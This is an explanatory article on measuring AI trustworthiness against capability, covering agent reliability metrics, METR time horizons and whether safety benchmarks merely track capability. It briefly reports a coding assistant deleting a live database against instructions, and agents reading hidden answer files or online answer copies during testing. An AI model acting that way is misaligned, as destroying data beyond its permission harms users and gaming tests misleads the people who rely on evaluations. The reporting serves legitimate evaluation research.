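# Measuring AI trustworthiness against capability progress, and how the research is funded

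## What trustworthiness is and what it means for it to keep pace with capability

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of the properties that make it reasonable to rely on the system: that it works consistently, for example, that it is unlikely to cause harm, and that people outside the company that built it can check such things. Most current discussion concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write text, answer questions, produce computer code and take on a wide range of other tasks. The most capable of these at any given time are the frontier models. Many of them now work as agents, which carry out tasks of several steps by using tools such as web browsers, code or databases. (The word has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, so two studies of "agents"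 may concern rather different systems.)

Researchers often say that the capability of AI systems, meaning what the systems can do at their best, has outpaced their trustworthiness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev wrote with more than 100 contributors, makes this claim in at least two forms. One passage compares investment in capabilities with efforts on safety, and another compares the growth of capabilities, deployment and revenue with the ability to measure and manage risks. A person could accept either claim and reject the other, so whether capability has outpaced trustworthiness depends a good deal on what the words mean.

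### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude someone has towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research across several disciplines, philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction and agree that both depend on the task and the situation. A programmer may have good reason to rely on an assistant for renaming variables but not for changing a payment system.

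People form impressions of AI systems from limited cues, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe, so a system may seem trustworthy without being so, or the reverse. What people do is different again. In one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their own judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. For this reason neither opinion surveys nor adoption figures can stand in for a measurement of trustworthiness. (Some philosophers argue that nobody can really trust a machine, only rely on it as one relies on a chair, because trust presupposes something like good will in the other party. Even if they are right, one can still ask whether the reliance is justified.)

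Official definitions of trustworthiness are broad. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI systems that change after release, cites a specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, with properties such as accountability, controllability, privacy and reliability. Under this definition, a system that performs well is not trustworthy if nobody can check its performance. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, likewise treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient. Its clearer example is a language model that is biased against certain groups, which could be perfectly consistent and still not deserve reliance. Its other example, a self-driving car that people judge untrustworthy because it drives unlike a human, is arguably about trust rather than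 trustworthiness.

### Capability, reliability, safety and transparency

Researchers usually measure capability as accuracy, the share of tasks a system completes. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system does what it can do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) break reliability down into twelve metrics. They argue that it is independent of capability, so improving capability does not automatically improve reliability.

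An average is not enough because two agents with the same average can differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose two agents each complete 80 per cent of the tasks on a test. Agent A completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every attempt and always fails the other 20, while Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt. If a tester runs each task five times, A succeeds on all five attempts for 80 per cent of the tasks, and B for only about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The more forgiving pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and by that measure B scores higher, at almost 100 per cent against A's 80. A's owner can learn which tasks not to give it, but B's owner can't because B could fail on any task.

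Rabanser and colleagues give a real example of a capable system that was not reliable. An AI assistant that could write and run programs, made by the software company Replit, deleted a live database although it had been instructed not to. The protection system of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, does only one job, which is to shut the reactor down when conditions warrant it. Engineers require it to respond the same way every time, so people have good grounds for relying on it for that purpose.

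Reliability engineers ask for more than consistency. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) accept a claim of reliability only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and includes documented evidence. They note that changing the model, the prompt or the tools can make that evidence out of date. The definition of failure also has to widen as systems become more autonomous. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have failed, and testing the language model alone might well have missed the problem.

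Safety has a broad and a narrow sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Rabanser and colleagues use the word only for how much harm follows when a system fails, and exclude deliberate attacks from their study. Two "safety scores" may therefore measure largely different things. Reliability also does not guarantee safety in the broad sense, since a model could consistently help with cyberattacks.

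Transparency is the extent to which a developer discloses how a model was built, what its properties are and how it is used, so it is a property of the developer more than of the system. Bengio and colleagues call this institutional transparency and distinguish it from algorithmic transparency, which is how well anyone can know what led to a particular output. A company could publish its training data and all its test results while the inner workings of its model remained obscure.

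### Benchmarks, construct validity and rank correlation

Many of the numbers in this debate come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tasks also represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

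Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without calculators, to show how a benchmark can fall short. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Tests of trustworthiness face a further difficulty because researchers do not agree on what a word like "harmlessness" means. Benchmark results alone also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap".

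One way to examine a test's validity is to compare its scores with those from other tests. They should agree closely with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if two mathematics tests agreed no better with each other than with a test of history trivia, there would be little reason to think that they measured mathematical ability rather than some general facility with benchmarks. Safety tests raise the same doubt, and critics use the term safetywashing for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

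The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which runs from −1 to +1. One ranks the models on each test, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and no two models tie. If five models come out in the same order on both tests except that two neighbours swap places, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical orders give +1 and exactly opposite orders give −1.

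The value of ρ depends only on how each score ranks the models. Suppose that over five successive models a capability score rises from 30 to 90 and a safety score rises from 50 to 54, with each model scoring higher than the last on both. Then ρ is exactly 1, although the capability score has risen fifteen times as much. Safety can therefore fall behind capability even when the rank correlation between them is strong.

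### Four readings of the claim

The statement that capability has outpaced trustworthiness can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

In the most literal sense, trustworthiness fails to keep pace with capability when trustworthiness scores rise more slowly than capability scores. Researchers can look for this by running agents on the same task many times and recording how much the outcomes vary. They can also compare many models' scores statistically to find out whether safety tests measure anything besides capability, or put successive models through the same scenarios to see whether newer ones behave better.

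It can also mean that trustworthiness improves, but the level people need rises faster because systems act with less supervision. *New Paper*, a commentary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on their own study, distinguishes tools that assist a person from tools that act alone. Tools that assist can be less reliable because someone reviews their output. For high-stakes autonomous work, the paper estimates that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent before unreliability stopped mattering. In aviation, where reliability requirements are very strict, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

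An AI system can improve and still fall short of the reliability its users need. Suppose that an assistant makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its actions and that a human reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten. One action in 1,000 then goes wrong unnoticed. If the developer halves the error rate and the user, impressed, stops using the reviewer, that figure rises to five in 1,000. Longer tasks have a similar effect. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 per cent of the time, if the steps fail independently and it cannot correct itself. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.99 per cent of the steps right. To tell whether the required reliability is rising faster than the actual reliability, researchers need information about what people delegate to AI systems, how closely they supervise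 the work and how serious a failure would be, as well as test scores.

The third possible meaning is that developers disclose less than they used to. The evidence here is a matter of audit: outsiders go through what companies publish, grade it and compare it with earlier years, and they keep records of incidents that have come to light. (The Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, gathers some of this material.)

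Lastly, people may mean that a smaller share of money and researchers goes to trustworthiness research, which covers work on the reliability, safety, transparency and oversight of AI systems. Evidence for or against this comes from figures on grants, budgets, staff and publications. The share can fall even when funding grows. If funding for such research doubled from $10 million to $20 million while total spending on AI rose from $1 billion to $4 billion, the share would fall from 1 per cent to half a per cent.

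All four could be true together, but none implies the others. A developer might make its models steadily more dependable while publishing less about them, or publish everything about a model that often fails. A falling share of funding might do no harm if general advances in AI also made systems more reliable, and a rising share might achieve nothing if the money went to research that did not work. There are probably causal links, since underfunded research seems likely to produce slower gains and outsiders find it harder to measure a system when its developer says little about it. But those links are hypotheses that need their own evidence, and counting grants does not measure how reliable AI systems are.

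### Why there is no common unit

Even comparing scores directly is not straightforward, because capability and trustworthiness have no common unit. Suppose a model's accuracy on hard tasks rises from 40 to 70 per cent, and the share of its runs in which it obeys all its instructions rises from 98 to 99.5 per cent. Two correct calculations give opposite answers about which improved more. Capability gained more in percentage points (30 against 1.5), but compliance had the larger proportional fall in failures (75 per cent against 50 per cent).

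Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own work. If the trend in their reliability scores continued in a straight line, agents would become perfectly reliable in about three years. They do not believe this, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so that going from 90 to 99 per cent takes roughly as much effort as going from 99 to 99.9. Their assumption is plausible, but it also implies that steady progress can look like a stall on an ordinary chart. Agents improving at that constant pace from 90 per cent would gain nine points in the first period and less than one in the next.

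Scores also leave out how much people use a system. A failure rate can fall while the number of failures grows, as in this example:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Failures per year | 20,000 | 100,000 |

The failure rate has halved while use has grown tenfold, so there are five times as many failures (½ × 10 = 5). To keep the number at 20,000, the developer would have had to cut the rate to 0.2 per cent. Whether trustworthiness has kept pace therefore depends on who is judging it. A person handing over a single task is better off than before, but an insurer or a public service that has to deal with the consequences faces a larger problem.

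Air travel faced the same problem decades ago. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times, in *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?*, forecast that soon after the turn of the century a major airline accident could happen somewhere in the world every two or three weeks, even with the accident rate still falling. The GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, later estimated that fatal accidents in American general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) could rise from an average of 380 a year to 484 by 2007 if flight hours grew as projected and the fatal accident rate did not improve. Two national commissions had by then recommended cutting the accident rate by 80 per cent over ten years. After such a cut, traffic could grow fivefold before the number of accidents returned to its old level.

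Aviation authorities could make such calculations because they knew how many hours aircraft flew. For AI, the equivalent of flight hours might be hours of work, number of tasks or number of tool calls, but Pan and colleagues note that people who record AI failures rarely record this figure. Without that figure, a rise in reported incidents could mean that systems have become worse, that more people are using them, or both.

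## Experiments that run AI agents on the same task many times

Researchers who set the tasks themselves know how many an agent has attempted, a figure missing from most records of AI failures. They can also repeat a task to see whether the agent does the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models and presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their data support the claim that reliability has lagged behind capability, but whether the gains in reliability were small depends on which part of it is measured and on what scale.

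### How the Princeton experiment worked

Six of the models came from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic, all released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each was tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). GAIA has 165 questions that most people find conceptually simple but that take several steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The answer is usually a short fact and must match the correct one exactly. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated airline passenger, follows the airline's policies and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the 26 that had passed a check.

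The team ran every task five times with the same wording. For models with an adjustable "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is, they set it to zero. Any remaining variation in those runs had to come from other sources, such as rounding differences in the provider's computers.

The researchers then changed the test conditions in several ways. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. In other runs, tools had a 20 per cent chance of failing, or data arrived with renamed fields and different date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read records of the agents' actions and judged whether they had broken any rules and how serious their errors were.

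Rabanser and colleagues expected reliability to improve slowly, which could have biased their choice of metrics. They therefore settled the list before running the experiments.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

The team took its four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long judged reliability by more than a system's average performance.

| Dimension | Metric | What the researchers compare |
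|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of the same task |
| | Actions, by type | The mix of actions in each run |
| | Actions, by order | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls across runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy with original and altered data formats |
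| | Prompt | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual rate of success |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on tasks that succeeded and on tasks that failed |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

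Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. An agent that always succeeds on a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because in both cases the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. With five runs, one failure lowers the score for a task to 0.36, and two or three failures lower it to 0.04.

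Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999. The chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. A programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works will almost always get working code, but an airline whose agent handles the same request from five passengers has only about a 59 per cent chance of satisfying all of them. The consistency score would also be 0.64 for an agent that failed 90 per cent of the time, so it means little without the agent's accuracy.

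(Five runs are few, and they make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. On average the measured score exceeds the true one by 4p(1 − p)/5, which in this example gives 0.71 instead of 0.64.)

Each robustness metric is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under disturbance to its normal accuracy. If rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent, prompt robustness is 60/80, or 0.75. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under disturbance.

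Predictability concerns what agents report about themselves. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks in which it has 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is a separate matter. One takes every pair made up of a success and a failure and counts how often the success had the higher confidence, so that random ratings score about 0.5. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and gets 70 per cent of them right has perfect calibration, yet its owner has no idea which answers to check. The Brier score combines the two:

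Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90 per cent confident loses 0.01 on a task it completes and 0.81 on one it fails.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of three dimensions:

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Consistency is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The team calculates safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They leave it out of R because the worst harms are rare and an average would hide them. For example, one agent broke a rule in 6 per cent of its tasks, and those violations were of about medium severity on average, but its safety score was still 0.97.

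### What improved and what barely moved

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they then failed, while the stated confidence of newer models, particularly Claude models, is much closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose stated confidence was consistently below its success rate. Calibration was worse on τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models.

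The most recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the rules included checking a customer's identity and not changing a booking without permission. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in all models.

Consistency has improved little. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again, and the amount of computing they used on the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

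Confidence discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. It generally rose on τ-bench, but from a very low base. For most models, keeping only the agent's most confident answers would have been no better than picking answers at random; the only exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, for which it would have helped modestly.

Most agents did almost as well with broken tools or altered data formats, but they did worse when the instructions were reworded, especially on GAIA. According to the team, a slight misreading matters less on τ-bench because that benchmark leaves agents few valid courses of action. On GAIA, a reworded question can start an agent on a different web search, and the agent may never get back to the right one.

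The final version of the study added four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the team's current results. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The GAIA result is good evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy because the comparison is between successive models from the same companies.

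### A wrong formula and leaked answers

The first public version of the study contained a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency. The researchers divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But they calculated the variation with a formula meant for estimating a larger population's variation from a sample, which gives a figure 1.25 times too large for five pass-or-fail runs. Whenever any runs disagreed, the score came out as 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, and the software replaced it with zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in three.

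Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the team replaced the formula with (2p − 1)². Scores had ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75 and now range from 0.55 to 0.87, although the set of models and the test software also changed. Agents are thus more consistent than the first version suggested, though the researchers report the same general trend.

The test software had also allowed agents to find the answers to the GAIA benchmark. The correct answer to each question was in a file that the agent was not supposed to read but could open. The names of some folders revealed which benchmark the agent was taking. In many cases, an agent with web access went straight to an online copy of the answers. The team has fixed all three problems.

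An agent that looks up answers will seem more accurate than it is, and probably more consistent. A missing software component made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file, which lowered their accuracy but raised their consistency, since failing every time counts as consistent. When the team removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability improved for almost every agent, because agents no longer lost marks for being confident in correct answers that the answer key marked wrong. Some apparent unreliability in agents may therefore come from errors in the test.

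### Gains as scores and gains as remaining failures

As the previous section showed, which of two gains looks larger can depend on whether one counts points or remaining failures. To check how much this choice affects the study's conclusion, the table below uses scores from the tracker to compare the five least accurate of the 15 agents with the five most accurate. All scores are out of 100, and the shortfall is 100 minus the score.

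| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Gain in points | Fall in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.6 | 76.8 | 44 | 66% |
| Overall reliability | 73.4 | 85.2 | 12 | 44% |
| Rule compliance | 84.8 | 96.8 | 12 | 79% |
| Calibration | 54.2 | 85.6 | 31 | 69% |
| Robustness | 89.8 | 95.2 | 5 | 53% |
| Outcome consistency | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10 | 35% |
| Confidence discrimination | 59.6 | 66.8 | 7 | 18% |

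Accuracy rose by almost four times as many points as overall reliability between the two groups of agents. Accuracy gained 66 per cent of the points still available, and reliability gained 44 per cent. Reliability still lags, but its gain is hard to call small. Choosing the groups by accuracy somewhat exaggerates the gap in accuracy. Comparing the five least reliable agents with the five most reliable gives 61 per cent for accuracy and 46 per cent for reliability. The groups differ in capability and not necessarily in age, so the comparison shows how far reliability rises with accuracy rather than how fast it has risen over time.

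Switching from points to proportional change makes the most difference for rule compliance. Compliance gained no more points than reliability as a whole, but the share of tasks with a violation fell from about 15 to 3 per cent, proportionally more than the share of failed tasks did. The overall score also excludes compliance, and so omits the area of greatest progress. Consistency and discrimination lag on either scale, so "small" is a fair description of their gains, but not of those in calibration or compliance.

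Measuring progress in points understates it, partly because the reliability scores can vary only within a narrow range. The least reliable of the 15 agents failed five out of six tasks and still scored 0.69. Its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it failed so consistently. An agent that reported 50 per cent confidence in everything would get a Brier score of 0.75 without any information about its own abilities. Most agents were already near the maximum for robustness, which makes up a third of the total score.

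The scores also favour more accurate models in other ways. An agent that always reports 90 per cent confidence becomes much better calibrated as its accuracy rises from 30 to 80 per cent, even though it is no better at predicting when it will fail. This could explain some of the measured improvement, but not Opus 4.7's tendency to underrate itself. The Brier score has a similar weakness. An agent with accuracy a that always reports a as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.84 when a is 80 per cent. The three most accurate agents on the tracker, all at 79 or 80 per cent, scored only 0.80 or 0.81, so they would have scored higher by reporting their average success rate every time.

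### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as agents A and B did in the previous section, where only A always failed on the same tasks. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, because an agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that makes no mistakes, but they consider it "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from that point and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

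The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because capability limits how inconsistent an agent can be well before the agent is perfect. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Agents can therefore differ widely in consistency at 80 per cent accuracy, where A and B would score 1 and 0.36, but hardly at all at 99 per cent.

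The tracker's figures also show a rank correlation of about 0.88 between accuracy and overall reliability across the 15 agents, so more capable agents were usually more reliable. Part of this correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. The reliability metrics are therefore less independent of accuracy in practice than in principle.

The argument about harder benchmarks also depends on what the agent is for. Changing airline bookings doesn't get harder when benchmarks do, and an agent that does only that job could one day be accurate enough that consistency stops mattering. As described in the previous section, the researchers put that threshold at 99.9 per cent or higher for high-stakes autonomous work. But people tend to give better agents harder jobs, and consistency then matters again. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee robustness. An agent could complete 99 per cent of tasks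 as the benchmark words them but far fewer when customers phrase the same requests in their own way.

Critics might object instead that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. The researchers agree, and suggest that users drop or reweight metrics that do not suit their purpose.

### Two benchmarks, one setup each and an AI judge

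The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do, and one of them, τ-bench, has only 26 tasks. Running the same tasks again does not make up for having so few, so the standard error on an accuracy of 80 per cent can be as much as 8 percentage points. Small differences between two models on τ-bench may therefore be due to chance. The trend across 15 models is more reliable, particularly since models from all three companies show much the same pattern. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Google, gave the team computing credits.

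The team also used only one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and decides, for example, whether to retry after an error. Commercial coding agents have more elaborate scaffolds, and the researchers say that a different one could produce a quite different reliability profile. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but the current results describe models in a fairly plain setup, not the products that most people use. On the other hand, the temperature setting may overstate some agents' consistency, because they are most accurate at a higher temperature, where their results would probably vary more.

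The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model than most of those it was assessing. An open review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, points out that it is circular to use one AI system of unknown reliability to measure the harm done by another. Severity is the weaker of the two safety scores because the best agents broke so few rules that their severity scores come from a handful of cases. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but ten of the 15 agents on the tracker score 0.50 or less, which means their average violation was weighted at least as heavily as a medium one.

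The same review, though favourable overall, questions whether self-reported confidence is a good basis for measuring predictability, because the answer can change with the wording of the question. The Princeton team defends the method because companies that sell access to frontier models do not usually let customers see the internal probabilities, so asking the agent is often all a user can do. The review also questions the equal weights in the overall score, since a bank would care far more about a wrong payment than about an unpredictable computing bill. For choosing an agent for a particular job, the separate metrics are more useful than the average.

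### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80 per cent chance. The agent may finish a task much faster than a person would.

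The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If one sets the chance of success to 0.8 and solves for t, the 50 per cent horizon turns out to be 4^(1/b) times the 80 per cent horizon. The ratio between them therefore depends only on b. A small ratio means that an agent does almost everything up to a certain length and almost nothing beyond it. A large one means that it fails quite often even on tasks well within its range.

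In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5, released in 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The ratio is about 5.5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. GPT-5's horizon was about 49 per cent longer than o3's at the lower standard of reliability and 25 per cent longer at the higher one. This fits the Princeton finding, though the uncertainty in such estimates could easily account for a difference of that size. If GPT-5's curve held at 99 per cent reliability, its horizon there would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

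The ratio does not show whether an agent is consistent. An agent with an 80 per cent success rate at some task length could complete the same four-fifths of tasks every time, or complete each task four times in five. METR reports a mixture. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had varying results on the rest. The Princeton formula would give it an outcome consistency of at least 0.67 on those tasks, which is within the range of scores on the tracker.

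METR considers the trends in the 50 and 80 per cent time horizons to be very similar. If so, the ratio between the two horizons stays roughly constant, but reliability on a given task can still improve steadily. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape while the horizon doubled four times, the chance of success on a 25-minute task would rise from 80 to about 97 per cent. Agents would still fail half the time on tasks as long as their new 50 per cent horizon. Much of the disagreement about whether agents are becoming reliable comes from looking at only one of these two failure rates.

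However, the similarity of the trends is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) acknowledges that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons are not fully independent estimates, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom separately. Better performance on tasks that an agent usually fails can even lower its 80 per cent horizon. A reader commented under the forum post *METR Time Horizons* that the two figures used to move together but no longer did. Such a change could be real or could result from the curve fitting.

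The same ratio is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon is within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in ability can change it a lot.

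Errors in the human times are less of a problem for the ratio. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplied all the human times by the same factor would cancel out of the ratio, but not if that factor grew with task length.

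### Models of late 2026

The newest model in the Princeton experiment dates from May 2026, so evidence about later models has to come from other kinds of test. METR's figures have risen very fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fell short of people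 on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

Results from inside the companies suggest a wider gap between the two levels of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80 per cent horizons at OpenAI and Google with an estimate of what METR's method would have given for the best models of September 2026. That estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

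If those numbers are right, tasks that OpenAI's agents complete about half the time are roughly ten to twenty times as long as those they complete 80 per cent of the time. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the ratio is 5.5. The figures may not all refer to the same month or model, and Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of capability, not from METR's own tests. Still, one would expect a larger ratio in real work, where a short task can fail because the instructions were vague or an essential file was missing. Some tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete eight of every nine possible tasks to reach 80 per cent, and its measured horizon would understate its ability.

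Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six recent models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though the two in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch tested the quality of the models' work and did not repeat the Princeton experiment, so its results don't show whether these models are more consistent than their predecessors.

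## Statistical studies of whether safety scores only reflect capability

The Princeton team's reliability scores tended to rise with accuracy, partly because of how the team calculates them. Similarly, a new model may score higher than its predecessor on a safety benchmark because its developer made it safer, or because the benchmark mostly measures knowledge and reasoning, which were improving anyway. In the second case, the higher score is not evidence that trustworthiness is keeping pace with capability.

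Several research groups have compared the scores of many models to find out whether safety scores only reflect capability. Models rank in much the same order on some safety benchmarks as on capability benchmarks, but in a quite different or even opposite order on others.

### The capability-correlation method

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced the method that most later studies build on or react to. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores varied more.

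They then reduced the 12 scores for each model to one by taking the first principal component:

capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂,

where Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j. A computer chooses the weights w to spread the models out as much as possible, under the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 on the resulting scale and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

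This single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. The figure mostly reflects how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would capture (1 + 11r)/12 of the variation. The average correlation was 0.675, which gives 70 per cent. Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give about 8 per cent.

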